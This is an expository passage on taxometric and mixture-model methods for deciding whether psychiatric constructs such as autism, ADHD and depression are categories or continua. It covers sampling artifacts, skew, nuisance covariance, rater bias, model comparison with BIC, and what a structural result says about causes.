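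Frazier and colleagues used models that allow both groups and continuous differences within groups. Among 2,701 siblings, they preferred a model with two groups. The smaller group had stronger autistic traits and contained 9 percent of the children. These children had reached early milestones slightly later, speaking their first words at 12.6 months on average instead of 10.9, and their first phrases at 22.6 months instead of 18.7. About half were girls, compared with a fifth of the autistic group in the full sample. The researchers saw this higher share as a sign that parents may overlook autism in girls.

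An earlier article by Frazier's group (2010) included a taxometric analysis of unaffected siblings. Toffalini and colleagues call it the only relatively unbiased taxometric evidence that autism as a disorder may be a taxon. The analysis avoids the most serious problem because nobody added diagnosed children to the sample.

But the sibling evidence also has weaknesses. Parents still had the autistic brother or sister in mind when they rated these children. In the 2011 analysis, a model with three groups fit better than the one with two, but Frazier and colleagues rejected it because the third group seemed to capture only extreme scores. Skewed scores could also have produced the second group. The late milestones don't prove that there is a category either, because the top 9 percent of a continuum would probably also have talked a little later than the rest.

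An analysis of autistic children alone is even less decisive. Frazier, Embacher and colleagues (2010), in *Autism Spectrum Disorders*, found that the children's symptoms varied by degree in two separate collections of families. They concluded that autism is a single category with a wide range of severity, but the upper end of a continuum that includes everyone would look the same. They kept the two collections apart, noting that an earlier study might have found subtypes because it combined two samples.

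So autism is still a more plausible taxon than ADHD, but the evidence depends too much on recruitment to establish that it is one. Few studies have sampled a single population, and not all of them found a category. *A taxometric analysis of Autism Spectrum Disorders in toddlers* (Boisjoli, 2010) found a continuum among toddlers at risk of developmental disabilities. The review by Toffalini and colleagues does not include this dissertation because it covers only journal articles. Studying an at-risk population is one way to find more cases without merging separate groups, although it leaves out most typical children. The alternative is a very large general sample, and in 2011 Frazier and colleagues called for population studies of more than 10,000 people. If 2 percent of them were autistic, a sample of 10,000 would include about 200 cases, with none added from a clinic.

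## Which properties of the measurements can mislead the method?

Even a sample from a single population can give a misleading curve, because the curve's shape depends on the questions as well as the people who answer them. MAXCOV's flat line for a continuum depends on the variance of the factor F and the slope of each output indicator staying the same in every window. An indicator's slope is the amount its average score rises for each unit of F.

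Questionnaire items rarely have a constant slope. Cheerful people and slightly gloomy people both say no to a question about suicidal plans, so its slope is near zero at the low end of depression and steep only near the top.

The flat line expected for a continuum depends on how people and scores are distributed, whereas the peak follows from mixing two groups, whatever shape their scores have. *Latent class detection and class assignment* (2010), a comparison of MAXEIG with a rival model, lists the absence of distributional assumptions as a strength of taxometric procedures, but this holds only for the peak.

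### Items that few people endorse

Suppose a questionnaire has ten yes-or-no items. A person's probability of saying yes is the same for every item but varies continuously across people, between 0 and 1. The researcher adds up eight items as the input and calculates the covariance of the other two among people with the same total, k.

If tendencies are spread evenly from 0 to 1, half of all answers are yes, and the covariance is (k + 1)(9 − k)/1,100. The depression questionnaire with the flat histogram fits this description, even though its trait is normally distributed. If instead only a tenth of answers are yes, and the share of people whose tendency exceeds t is (1 − t)⁹, the covariance is (k + 1)(17 − k)/6,156.

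| Yes answers among the eight | 0 | 2 | 4 | 6 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Half of answers are yes | 0.008 | 0.019 | 0.023 | 0.019 | 0.008 |
| A tenth of answers are yes | 0.003 | 0.007 | 0.011 | 0.013 | 0.013 |

Neither population contains groups. With the rarely endorsed items, more than half of the people say no to all eight. Their tendencies are all close to zero, so the other two items covary little among them. The covariance then climbs to almost five times its starting value and never falls. A small taxon at the right-hand end could produce the same pattern.

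*Robustness of taxometric analysis with skewed indicators* (Haslam and Cleland, 1996) reports a small simulation of MAXCOV with three levels of skew. It concludes that the procedure is unlikely to produce a false taxon even when skew is considerable, but that researchers must take care to distinguish a rare taxon from a skewed continuum. The two conclusions are compatible if researchers require the curve to fall again after its peak. They would then not mistake the skewed continuum in the table for a taxon, but they would also miss any real taxon too small to produce a fall.

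Simulated comparison data are the usual remedy for skew. Denson and Earleywine cited skew as their reason for simulating ten dimensional and ten taxonic data sets to compare with their survey of cannabis users. The comparison works only if the two kinds of simulated data produce different curves. McGrath, Neubauer and colleagues (2008), in *Instructional set and the structure of responses to rating scales*, note that a procedure may be useless for a particular data set if the simulated curves are very similar. In their own study, the two MAMBAC curves differed relatively little. Researchers should therefore look at the two comparison curves before calculating a CCFI. If a small taxon and a skewed continuum would both produce the same rising curve, the real curve will lie closer to one than the other only by chance. Adding items that people with mild symptoms endorse addresses the cause of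 the skew.

### Coarse answers and few indicators

The peak in the first row of the table comes from the yes-or-no format. An item of average difficulty has its steepest slope in the middle of the trait's range, and the covariance is highest there. Items with many response levels can follow the trait more evenly.

Yes-or-no items also make it hard to sort people, because a single item divides a sample into only two windows, too few for a curve. Researchers therefore add up the remaining items to form the input, as in the example. Ruscio, in *Taxometric analysis with dichotomous indicators*, found that MAXCOV adapted to such items can still distinguish categories from continua, but needs particularly large samples and highly valid indicators. Adding up only a few items gives many people the same total, and the program has to divide them between windows arbitrarily. McGrath and colleagues ran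 each analysis ten times to reduce the effect of this.

Removing weak items can leave too few. Carvalho and colleagues dropped two of the five items in one of their sets on suicidal thoughts because they did not reach the recommended validity of 1.25. Fewer items give fewer curves to average, so chance bumps are less likely to cancel out.

### Indicators that correlate within the groups

Nuisance covariance can move a real peak or hide it. In the mixture formula, it adds p · cov_taxon + (1 − p) · cov_complement to the term p(1 − p)DxDy that produces the peak. If each group's covariance is the same in every window, the highest point of the curve is where the taxon's share is

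p = ½ + (cov_taxon − cov_complement) / (2DxDy)

The table below shows three cases in which the groups lie 1.25 standard deviations apart on both indicators, so that DxDy is about 1.56.

| Taxon share in the window | 0 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.75 | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No nuisance covariance | 0.00 | 0.29 | 0.39 | 0.29 | 0.00 |
| 0.5 in both groups | 0.50 | 0.79 | 0.89 | 0.79 | 0.50 |
| 0.8 in the taxon, none in the complement | 0.00 | 0.49 | 0.79 | 0.89 | 0.80 |

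In the last case the peak moves to a window where three quarters of the people belong to the taxon. Meehl's method assumes the share there is one half, so it underestimates the taxon's base rate. The curve also falls by only 0.09 after its peak, less than the standard error of a covariance in a window of 100 people. If the complement has the larger covariance, the curve tilts the other way and the method overestimates the base rate. Once the difference between the two covariances reaches DxDy, the curve has no peak.

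Hidegkuti and De Boeck, in *A comparison of two approaches to investigate the categorical vs. dimensional nature*, tested how much the results depend on variation within the groups. They simulated two groups of 200 people answering 11 items on a four-point scale, with about 20 data sets for each design. When everyone in a group had the same level of the trait, the CCFI correctly indicated a category in 84 percent of data sets with MAXCOV and in all of them with MAMBAC. When levels varied within each group, with a standard deviation half the distance between the groups, it did so in 10 percent with MAXCOV and in none with MAMBAC.

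The test was severe, since the simulation's settings imply that a single item separated the groups by about 1.1 standard deviations in the first design and slightly less than 1.0 in the second, both below the recommended minimum. The trait's distribution also had only one peak in the second design, because its two halves lay just two standard deviations apart. Even so, the small drop in validity between the designs can't explain such a collapse.

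The composite input probably contributed to it. Within a group, two items in the second design correlated at no more than about 0.23, below the recommended limit of 0.30. But MAMBAC compared each item with the sum of the other ten. Summing items cancels much of their noise, so the sum follows the trait more closely than any one item does and correlates with the remaining item at about 0.4. Researchers who form composites to cope with coarse items can therefore increase nuisance covariance without noticing if they check only the correlations between single items.

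### Why good indicators of a continuum fail the check

Toffalini and colleagues suspected that good indicators of a continuum almost inevitably correlate among undiagnosed people, and we can calculate how strongly. Suppose the trait is normally distributed, the top tenth receive a diagnosis, and all indicators depend on the trait equally.

| Indicator validity | Correlation among undiagnosed people |
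|---|---|
| 1.25 | 0.29 |
| 1.50 | 0.41 |
| 2.00 | 0.71 |

When the hidden variable is a dimension, an indicator that just meets the minimum for validity has a correlation close to the 0.30 limit, and any better indicator exceeds it. A category doesn't have this constraint, because membership alone can separate the groups. Strictly enforcing the limit would therefore exclude many of the best measures of dimensions and leave categories overrepresented among published results.

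In the autism data of Frazier and colleagues, the more valid indicators also correlated more strongly within each group. Three eye-tracking indicators with an average validity of 1.29 correlated at 0.71 among autistic participants and 0.60 among the others. Seven weaker indicators from the same people, with an average validity of 0.85, correlated at 0.36 and 0.27.

One set, eight clinicians' ratings of behavior, met both recommendations, with a validity of 1.25 and correlations of 0.28 among autistic participants and 0.14 among the others. But a continuum could have met them too. About 81 percent of the people in that data set were autistic, and splitting a single normally distributed continuum in the same proportion would give correlations of about 0.29 and 0.13 at the same validity.

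High correlations between measurements within a group can hide a category, as in the simulation by Hidegkuti and De Boeck. They can also occasionally make a continuum look like a category, as in the simulation by Toffalini and colleagues.

Researchers can remove some nuisance covariance by merging items that ask about the same symptom in different words. Merging doesn't help when the items correlate because they all measure the construct. A 1995 chapter by Meehl extends MAXCOV to data with sizeable nuisance covariance, but most current studies use the ordinary procedures with comparison data.

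### Raters who expect two groups

A rater who believes that people come in two kinds may decide which kind a person is and then score every item to match. The scores will rise and fall together across a boundary, as they would if the category were real.

Raters' expectations can affect whether their ratings look categorical or dimensional. In 2003, Theodore Beauchaine and Everett Waters asked undergraduates to rate essays by 75 applicants to graduate school, using six criteria (Neubauer and McGrath, 2004, *A Taxometric Analysis of Experimenter-Induced Response Bias on Self-Report Data*). They told some raters that the writers had gone on to show the full range of performance, and told others that the writers had either struggled or excelled. The instructions were otherwise the same, but the first group's ratings came out as dimensional and the second group's as categorical. Beauchaine and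 Waters advised researchers not to rely on rating scales alone.

The raters knew nothing about the applicants except their essays. According to McGrath and colleagues, there was a cash prize for the rater who best predicted which students would succeed, so a rater who believed the instructions had a financial reason to sort the essays into two groups.

Neubauer and McGrath tried similar instructions on 115 students who filled in four personality questionnaires about themselves. They told 54 of the students that most people score either very high or very low. The answers looked dimensional in both groups. Among the 54, the estimated base rates were 0.50 from MAMBAC, 0.77 from MAXEIG, and 0.06 and 1.00 from the two L-Mode estimates. A continuum should produce this kind of disagreement. With so few students, though, the procedures might have missed a category even if there was one.

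In the much larger 2008 study, 608 students used five scales to describe themselves and someone they knew well (for more than nine years, on average). About half the students read that most people fall into one of two groups. The curves again looked dimensional whatever the instructions, and every CCFI either indicated a continuum or lay between 0.40 and 0.60.

Expectations therefore seem to matter less when people describe themselves or a close friend. But McGrath and colleagues changed several things at once, so their study can't show whether familiarity, the smaller number of people to rate or the absence of a prize made the difference. One sentence on a questionnaire is also a weaker influence than a clinician's training or a parent's knowledge of a child's diagnosis. A clinician who rates dozens of patients after brief interviews is in some ways closer to the undergraduates with their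 pile of essays.

Comparison data do not protect against a false category created by raters' judgments, because the ratings do contain two groups. The remedy is to include measures that do not depend on a rater's judgment, such as test performance or eye movements.

### More than two groups, or groups with different patterns

Taxometric procedures test for one boundary, but a construct might have several. Suppose three groups have means of 0, 2 and 4 on every indicator, and the indicators are uncorrelated within groups. A window divided equally between two neighboring groups has a covariance of 1, and a window containing only the middle group has a covariance of 0, so the curve has two peaks. If the input indicator separates the groups less accurately, the middle windows contain all three. When the shares are a quarter, a half and a quarter, the covariance is 2, and the peaks merge into one.

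Data from three distinct groups usually produce a curve closer to the categorical comparison curve than to the dimensional one, so a high CCFI is evidence for at least two groups, not exactly two. If there are three groups, the base-rate estimate has no clear meaning, because a single number cannot describe the sizes of all three.

Two groups can also differ in which symptoms they have rather than how many. Hidegkuti and De Boeck simulated groups with the same overall level but opposite patterns, so that the most common items in one group were the rarest in the other. Everyone within a group had the same level, which should have made the groups easy to separate. The CCFI nevertheless indicated a category in only 25 percent of data sets with MAXCOV and in none with MAMBAC, because the input was a sum of items in which the group differences canceled out. L-Mode, which weights each item separately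 and can use negative weights, produced two clear peaks. A researcher who expects qualitatively different groups should therefore reverse the scoring of some items or avoid summing them.

### Is a peak necessary or sufficient for two groups?

MAXCOV's original logic requires both that two groups always produce a peaked curve and that a continuum never does. Michael Maraun and Kathleen Slaney, psychologists at Simon Fraser University in Canada, examined the mathematics of the procedure for yes-or-no items in 2003 and for continuous indicators in 2005. Meehl derived the peak by assuming two groups, so his algebra alone can't justify inferring two groups from a peak.

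A peak in the MAXCOV curve is not sufficient evidence of a category. The ten-item questionnaire's curve peaks in the middle even though its trait is normally distributed. Continuous indicators can also produce a peak if their scores level off at both ends of the trait. A trait spread evenly between a lowest and a highest value can produce one too, because people near either limit have less room to differ from one another.

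A taxon can also exist without producing a visible peak. Suppose a taxon makes up 5 percent of the population and lies one standard deviation above the complement on the input, with normal scores in both groups. Members and nonmembers become equally common only at 3.4 standard deviations above the complement's mean. Fewer than one person in 1,000 scores that high, so in an ordinary sample the curve would end while still rising. Unequal nuisance covariance can remove the peak even when the taxon is large.

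Meehl had already faced a related challenge from a critic named Miller, and he replied in *American Psychologist* in 1996 with *MAXCOV pseudotaxonicity*. In a 1999 article quoted in the University of Minnesota list, he wrote that "no statistic is self-interpreting" and appealed to the logicians' rule of total evidence, under which people must judge a hypothesis by everything relevant that they know. On that view, a peak in one MAXCOV curve is not enough to establish whether a variable is a category or a dimension.

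That defense works for one version of the questionnaire but fails for another. With nine items as the input and one as the output, the MAMBAC curve is flat at 0.45. The two procedures disagree, so a careful researcher would not report a taxon. But in the version where the trait contributes four times as much as the noise, which gives the histogram a peak at each end, all three procedures falsely indicate a category. MAXCOV gives a peak, MAMBAC gives an arch that rises from about 0.61 near the ends to 0.68 in the middle, and L-Mode gives two humps.

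In this case, comparison data are a better check than agreement between procedures. Data simulated from a continuum, with the same yes-or-no answers and correlations, would produce the same peak, arch and humps, so the researcher could see that these shapes can appear without groups.

That answers the objection only for continuous traits that the simulation can reproduce. Indicators can be related differently at different levels of a trait. For example, weight loss might track depression closely among severely depressed people and hardly at all among everyone else. A simulated dimensional population that matches only the overall correlation would not reproduce that difference, so the real curve could lie closer to the categorical one even if depression is a dimension.

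Comparison data also failed to reveal the overlapping groups that Hidegkuti and De Boeck simulated. The CCFI mostly favored a continuum instead of falling near 0.50. So a low CCFI is good evidence against two well-separated groups, but much weaker evidence against groups that overlap heavily on the construct itself.

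## Do other statistical models answer the question better?

A taxometric procedure tests for one pattern that a category would produce, such as a peak in a curve of covariances. The main alternatives are models of the whole data set, which give a probability for every possible pattern of answers. A researcher fits one model with groups and another with a continuum to the same data, and prefers the one that makes the data more probable.

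### Models with groups, a continuum or both

Latent class analysis assumes that people belong to a small number of groups and that membership accounts for every correlation among the indicators. Within a group, knowing one answer doesn't help to predict another, an assumption known as local independence. The probability of a pattern of answers y₁ to y_K is then

p(y₁, …, y_K) = Σ p(c) · p(y₁|c) · … · p(y_K|c)

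where p(c) is the share of people in group c and the sum runs over all the groups.

Suppose a taxon contains 20 percent of people, and its members say yes to each of three questions with probability 0.8, while everyone else says yes with probability 0.1. About 10.3 percent of people will say yes to all three. If the answers were unrelated across the whole sample, only 1.4 percent would. Bayes' theorem gives each person's probability of belonging to the taxon, which is 99 percent after three yeses, 78 percent after two and 9 percent after one.

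With real data, the program has to estimate all these numbers. It starts from a guess, calculates each person's membership probabilities, uses them as weights to re-estimate the groups, and repeats the last two steps until the fit stops improving. It can settle on a poor solution, so researchers try several starting guesses.

Latent profile analysis does the same for continuous indicators, usually with a normal curve for each group. The common factor model makes the opposite assumption, that a continuum accounts for all the correlation. A factor mixture model allows both:

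xⱼ = μⱼg + λⱼF + eⱼ

Here μⱼg is the average of group g on indicator j, and F varies among the members of a group. The model becomes a latent profile model if F does not vary, and a factor model if there is only one group.

The mixed version matters because a real category may contain both mild and severe cases. Latent class analysis can represent differences in severity only by adding groups, so it may split a single continuum into mild, moderate and severe classes. The number of classes it finds therefore does not show how many distinct kinds of people there are.

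### Choosing between models

A model with more parameters can always fit at least as well as a simpler version of itself, so researchers penalize complexity. The most common criterion is the Bayesian information criterion (BIC):

BIC = k · ln(n) − 2 · ln(L)

L is the likelihood, the probability (or probability density) of the data under the best-fitting version of the model, k is the number of parameters, and n is the number of people. Researchers choose the model with the lower BIC. With five continuous indicators, a one-factor model has 15 parameters: a mean, a loading and an error variance for each indicator. A latent profile model with two groups and equal variances has 16. In a sample of 400, the extra parameter adds ln(400), or about 6 points, to the BIC, so the two-group model has the lower BIC only if it reduces −2 · ln(L) by more than that. The Akaike information criterion (AIC)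 adds 2 points per parameter whatever the sample size, so it favors complicated models more often.

### Groups and continua can imply the same covariances

BIC cannot distinguish groups from a continuum using means and covariances alone, because both models can imply the same values. One example is the two equally sized groups, two standard deviations apart on every indicator, that factor analysis cannot distinguish from a single factor. More generally, any latent profile model with K groups implies the same means and covariances as some model with K − 1 factors.

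If the groups in that example average −1 and +1, the two-group model is itself a factor model with loadings of 1. Its factor F takes only the values −1 and +1 instead of following a normal curve with the same variance. The models differ only in the distribution of F, so the evidence for either has to come from finer features of the data, such as the covariance within windows, which MAXCOV uses, or the average product of four indicators, which is 1 for the two groups and 3 for the normal factor. Higher moments like this average product are hard to estimate, because one person who scores 3 points above the mean on all four indicators adds 81 to the sum being averaged.

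The likelihood uses all of this information at once. With four indicators like these, 100 people would usually be enough for BIC to identify the groups. But that calculation assumes that a continuum must be normally distributed.

### Why a skewed continuum looks like two normal groups

Suppose that a population contains no groups and that its scores on a symptom scale follow a gamma distribution, a smooth curve with one hump and a long upper tail. The mean is 20 and the standard deviation is 10. The table compares the percentage of people in each range of scores with the percentages from a single normal curve and from two normal groups. One group contains 70 percent of people and has a mean of about 16 and a standard deviation of 6.5. The other has a mean of 29.5 and a standard deviation of 10.5.

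| Score | Skewed continuum | One normal curve | Two normal groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 10 | 14.3 | 15.9 | 14.1 |
| 10 to 20 | 42.4 | 34.1 | 43.4 |
| 20 to 30 | 28.2 | 34.1 | 27.1 |
| 30 to 40 | 10.9 | 13.6 | 10.7 |
| 40 to 50 | 3.2 | 2.1 | 4.0 |
| Above 50 | 1.0 | 0.1 | 0.8 |

The two-group model matches the continuum to within about one percentage point everywhere, while the single curve is off by as much as eight. In a sample of 500, the two-group model's BIC would be better by roughly 50 points on average, and researchers usually regard a difference of 10 as very strong evidence. A larger sample would strengthen the apparent evidence for two groups, even though the variable is continuous.

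BIC is working correctly here, because two normal groups describe these scores better than one. But this doesn't show that a category exists, since the only continuum in the comparison was a normal one. A researcher can add a factor model with a skewed factor to the comparison, or simulate data from a skewed continuum and see how often BIC favors two groups. The second approach uses the idea of comparison data from taxometrics.

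Rare symptoms produce skewed scores, and so do samples in which most people are healthy. In *Does nature have joints worth carving?*, Lubke and Miller show that the results of both taxometric procedures and mixture models depend on how common the symptoms are and on the type of sample.

### What the head-to-head simulations found

In *Detecting latent taxa*, Cleland, Rothschild and Haslam (2000) tested MAXCOV, MAMBAC, a mixture model and a standard form of cluster analysis on artificial data with and without a taxon. The two taxometric procedures and the mixture model were clearly better than cluster analysis, and the researchers recommend choosing among those three.

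Gitta Lubke and Stephen Tueller compared MAXEIG with factor mixture models in *Latent class detection and class assignment*. The mixture models were generally better at both detecting groups and assigning people to them. Very unequal group sizes hurt both methods, but groups that lay close together hurt MAXEIG much more than the mixture models. This is plausible because a mixture model with the right assumptions can use information that MAXEIG discards.

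Hidegkuti and De Boeck give the most detailed numbers, from tests of taxometric procedures against DIMCAT (short for Dimension/Category), a framework that fits models with and without groups and compares them by AIC and BIC. In one study they reanalyzed artificial data that Meehl and Yonce had made to validate taxometrics. The data had four normally distributed indicators and samples of 100 to 600 people, and covered 12 designs with two groups and 12 with a continuum. The table gives the lowest and highest percentage of correct answers across the designs.

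| Method | Two groups | Continuum |
|---|---|---|
| DIMCAT with BIC | 96 to 100 | 96 to 100 |
| DIMCAT with AIC | 72 to 100 | 68 to 96 |
| MAXCOV with CCFI | 84 to 100 | 72 to 100 |
| MAMBAC with CCFI | 96 to 100 | 67 to 100 |

All the methods did fairly well, and BIC did best. The older check on whether MAXCOV's base-rate estimates agree did very badly. The usual rule is to accept a category if the estimates' standard deviation is below 0.1, but in 10 of the 12 two-group designs the check never found a category under that rule.

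The gap was much wider in their simulated questionnaire of 11 four-point items. Across the ten designs that contained groups, the CCFI was right for an average of about 25 percent of data sets with MAXCOV and 23 percent with MAMBAC. DIMCAT with BIC was right for an average of 90 percent, even though a correct result required selecting the exact model behind the data from six candidates. In eight of the ten designs, however, the groups differed in which items their members endorsed, and such differences can cancel out when items are summed to form an input.

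L-Mode also did well, and its graphs showed two humps in eight of the ten designs. This makes sense mathematically, because if normal indicators all follow the trait equally closely, the likelihoods of the two-group and one-factor models differ only through each person's average score, and L-Mode plots a very similar quantity. But Hidegkuti and De Boeck judged the graphs by eye and knew the right answers, so this result is less secure than the one for DIMCAT.

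DIMCAT with BIC never found the two overlapping groups that MAXCOV and MAMBAC almost always missed. Even if researchers could observe the trait directly, groups two standard deviations apart would lower −2 · ln(L) by only about 8 to 10 points in a sample of 400, less than the 12 points BIC adds for the two extra parameters. When Hidegkuti and De Boeck doubled the distance between the groups, DIMCAT was right for all 20 data sets.

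These simulations favor mixture models partly because the artificial data came from the same families of models that DIMCAT fits, with normal traits and normal errors. Hidegkuti and De Boeck call for tests with skewed indicators. A fair comparison would include a skewed continuum like the one in the table of symptom scores, where an ordinary mixture model would probably do worse than the CCFI.

### Using both methods on real data

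Robert McGrath and Glenn Walters distinguished methods that estimate a model's parameters from methods that detect which type of model applies. *Illustration of Step-Wise Latent Class Modeling With Covariates and Taxometric Analysis* draws on this distinction and recommends using both. Its latent class analysis of children's ideas about physical phenomena found distinct types, but its taxometric results were ambiguous. The types are weak evidence of real groups, since latent class analysis can also divide a continuum into classes. *On the structure of psychoeducational constructs*, a 2025 study, still recommends much the same combination. Recent work has refined the use of these methods more than it has replaced them.

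A mixture model can add useful detail once there is good reason to believe that groups exist. In their autism study, Frazier and colleagues used latent class analysis to examine structures with up to five groups, which taxometric procedures cannot do. Latent class analysis also gave steadier estimates of the taxon's size. For three sets of indicators from the same parents' questionnaire, the taxometric base rates were 37, 54 and 84 percent, while the two-class model gave 48, 53 and 48 percent. The two-class estimates were all lower than the proportion of participants with a diagnosis, which was 60 percent.

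Six of the 14 articles that Toffalini and colleagues reviewed also used latent class analysis or another clustering method, and those results mostly matched the taxometric ones. But four of the six were at risk of admixture, which biases both kinds of analysis in the same direction.

When scores are skewed and nobody knows the shape of the underlying trait, taxometric analysis with comparison data is the safer way to test whether any groups exist. A mixture model is better when there may be several groups, or when indicators correlate within them, provided that the continuous models it is compared with are flexible enough.

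### Structures between a category and a continuum

Asking whether a variable is categorical or dimensional combines several questions that can have different answers. De Boeck, Wilson and Acton (2005) separate two of them in *A conceptual and psychometric framework for distinguishing categories and dimensions*, which introduced DIMCAT. The first is whether the members of a group differ from one another, and the second is whether the groups differ in quality or only in amount. A structure is fully category-like if members of a group are alike and the groups differ in quality, and fully dimension-like if members vary and the groups differ only in amount.

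Many plausible disorders would be neither purely categorical nor purely dimensional. For example, members of a depressive taxon could vary in severity but also have a different pattern of symptoms from everyone else. Meehl accepted that taxonicity is a matter of degree, writing in 1979 that "taxonicity itself is not taxonic". Waller and Meehl later described the real choice as between groups that also have dimensions, and dimensions alone.

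*Kinds versus continua* (2016), a review led by the psychometrician Denny Borsboom, argues that a hidden variable can be both a kind and a continuum, or neither. Besides factor mixture models, it discusses grade-of-membership models, in which the groups are distinct profiles but one person can belong partly to several, in any proportion. For example, someone might answer 70 percent like a typical depressed patient and 30 percent like a typical healthy person.

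The review also considers theories in which symptoms affect each other directly, as when poor sleep causes fatigue and fatigue lowers mood. On such theories a disorder may be continuous for some people and categorical for others. A simple equation shows how. Let x be a person's level of symptoms, a the amount of stress, and b the strength with which symptoms sustain one another, and suppose that x changes at the rate

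a + bx − x³

For a person with b = −1, symptoms rise smoothly from −1 to 1 as stress goes from −2 to 2. A person with b = 3 has two stable states at moderate stress. Their symptoms stay low until stress reaches 2, then jump from −1 to 2, and don't drop back until stress falls to −2.

A choice between category and dimension is too coarse for a population that contains both kinds of people. Finer models need more data, though, and even two overlapping groups on a single trait could not be detected in a sample of 400. A survey also records each person only once, so it can't show whether someone reached a high score gradually or in a jump. *Kinds versus continua* recommends following individuals over time and running experiments, which could show how a person's symptoms respond as stress rises and falls.

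## What does a verdict say about causes and diagnosis?

A taxonic result is evidence that a boundary exists, but very different processes can create one. Meehl reserved the word "taxon" for classes whose boundaries people discover. Anyone can define a class by picking a cutoff, such as a height of six feet or at least five of the nine symptoms of depression. Waldman and Lilienfeld (2001) explain in *Applications of Taxometric Methods to Problems of Comorbidity* that a taxon exists whether or not a researcher or clinician has noticed it. A doctor can therefore be wrong about which taxon a patient belongs to, whereas a manual that raised its requirement from five symptoms to six would change who counts as depressed without showing that the earlier classifications were mistaken.

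Meehl described several origins for taxa in *Factors and Taxa, Traits and Types* (1992) and *What's in a Taxon?* (2004). The simplest is a specific cause that people either have or lack, such as the single gene in his theory of schizophrenia. A taxon can also arise when many causes add up and produce an abrupt change at a threshold, or when social influences make a group of people alike, which Meehl called an "environment-mold" taxon.

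A taxon can arise from shared experience, without a genetic cause. Members of a small political sect, for example, read the same pamphlets and attend the same meetings, so someone who holds one of the sect's odd opinions probably holds the rest. A questionnaire about those opinions could reveal a taxon. If problem gambling is learned, as Haslam and colleagues speculate, a taxon of problem gamblers would have a similar origin.

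A taxometric curve can't separate the effects of how a group was selected from the effects of what its members later experienced together. Waldman and Lilienfeld point out that psychiatric inpatients, prisoners and NBA basketball players have all passed extreme thresholds on underlying dimensions. Mixing NBA players with other adults in a sample would therefore produce a pseudotaxon. But years of shared training and travel might also make the players alike in ways unrelated to height or talent.

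### Many causes can produce two groups

Cleft palate shows how a threshold works. In an embryo, two shelves of tissue must rise and meet within a short time to form the roof of the mouth. Many genes and conditions in the womb slightly speed or slow them. Suppose there are 100 such influences, each with an even chance of being harmful, and the palate stays open if 60 or more are. The number of harmful influences then follows a bell curve with a mean of 50 and a standard deviation of 5, and about 2.8 percent of children have a cleft. More than a third of those children have exactly 60 harmful influences, only one more than some children whose palates closed normally.

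The outcome is still a category. Feeding problems and unclear speech would occur together because children with a cleft tend to have both, so a large enough study could find a taxon. But a researcher who then looked for a single gene responsible would not find one.

Geneticists call this the multifactorial threshold model. *Using the tools of genetic epidemiology to understand sex differences* discusses it as one explanation for why some mental disorders are more common in men or in women. In the cleft palate example, lowering the threshold from 60 to 58 would raise the share of affected children to 6.7 percent, even if the harmful influences stayed the same.

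The threshold in this example is a property of the tissue. Reaching a diagnostic manual's threshold of five symptoms doesn't make a patient's symptoms suddenly worse. A psychological threshold would need its own mechanism, such as symptoms that sustain one another.

The result also depends on which part of the process the indicators measure. Measurements of how fast the shelves grow would look dimensional, but those of the consequences would look taxonic. Similarly, schizotypy could be a continuum of risk even if schizophrenia were a category. That would be nearly the reverse of Meehl's theory.

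### One cause can produce a continuum

A single cause can produce a continuum if people receive it in different amounts. Lead harms children's developing brains, and more lead does more harm. If lead pipes were the only reason children in a town differed in their test scores, the scores could vary smoothly with exposure. A taxometric study would correctly find a dimension, even though the differences had a single cause that replacing the pipes would remove.

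A cause that people either have or lack may still not produce a boundary that taxometric analysis can detect. For example, a gene variant that shifts every indicator by half a standard deviation divides the population into two groups, but MAXCOV gave poor estimates in Meehl and Golden's simulations when the groups were that close together.

Huntington's disease has a clear genetic cause but no exact cutoff. It occurs when a short stretch of DNA in one gene repeats too many times. People with 35 or fewer repeats do not develop the disease, people with 40 or more almost always do if they live long enough, and people with 36 to 39 may or may not. Fragile X syndrome, an inherited cause of intellectual disability, also depends on a number of repeats. Waldman and Lilienfeld cite some evidence, which other researchers dispute, that people just below its threshold have mild impairments. They call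 this "fuzzy taxonicity" and worry that such cases could prevent taxometric procedures from detecting a real category. They suggest testing the procedures on medical conditions with known causes, including Huntington's.

Twin studies do not settle the question either. In one ADHD study that Waldman worked on, genetic differences accounted for 91 percent of the variation in liability to the diagnosis and 75 percent of the variation in the continuous symptom score. The two figures did not differ significantly in statistical terms, and the researchers concluded that ADHD was a continuum. Waldman and Lilienfeld reject that inference because different genes could produce the diagnosis and the milder symptoms but have equally strong effects, or the same genes could matter more at high symptom levels.

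Latent structure is therefore a fairly weak clue to causes. Waldman and Lilienfeld treat any taxon that a taxometric study finds as provisional until outside evidence, such as the course of the illness or the response to treatment, supports it. But such evidence favors a category only if membership predicts something that severity alone does not.

### Is "taxon" itself a sharp concept?

In 2008 William Grove proposed that hidden variables are either taxonic or nontaxonic. Haslam (2009), in *The taxon concept is not taxonic*, replied that this position is incoherent. Meehl and others had long recognized causes that don't produce sharp boundaries. Haslam argues that once a theory allows for such causes, and for people who are intermediate members of a category, being a taxon becomes a matter of degree. He concludes that researchers should not draw strong conclusions about specific causes from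 taxonic findings, but not that the findings are arbitrary.

The equation for symptoms that sustain one another, a + bx − x³, suggests that both men had a point. If b, the strength of that mutual support, is zero or less, a person has one stable level of symptoms for any amount of stress, a. If b is above zero, the person has two stable levels within a certain range of stress. The boundary at zero is mathematically sharp, but a clinician would notice nothing as b crossed it, because the two levels start out very close together. In the middle of the range, where a is 0, they are 2√b apart, which is about 3.5 when b is 3 but only 0.2 when b is 0.01.

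Published results may support Grove less than they seem to. Haslam and colleagues saw signs of two humps in the distribution of the 317 average CCFIs in their meta-analysis, with few scores near 0.50. The humps may reflect how the index works more than how people differ, because an intermediate structure doesn't necessarily get an intermediate score. When Hidegkuti and De Boeck simulated overlapping groups, the CCFI mostly favored a continuum.

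### What a dimensional result leaves open

A low CCFI counts against separate groups, but it does not show that there is a single continuum. In *The Future DSM* (*Psychiatric Times*, 2026), the psychiatrist Awais Aftab describes three meanings of "dimension" that Hopwood and colleagues distinguished in 2023. In the loosest sense, a dimension is any summed score, such as a count of depressive symptoms. A stricter definition requires a single factor that explains why the symptoms occur together, and the strictest also requires evidence that this factor is distinct from related ones. A taxometric result does not establish that either of the stricter definitions is met.

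A continuum does not need a common cause. Socioeconomic status, for example, varies by degree, but no single hidden cause determines people's income, schooling and occupation.

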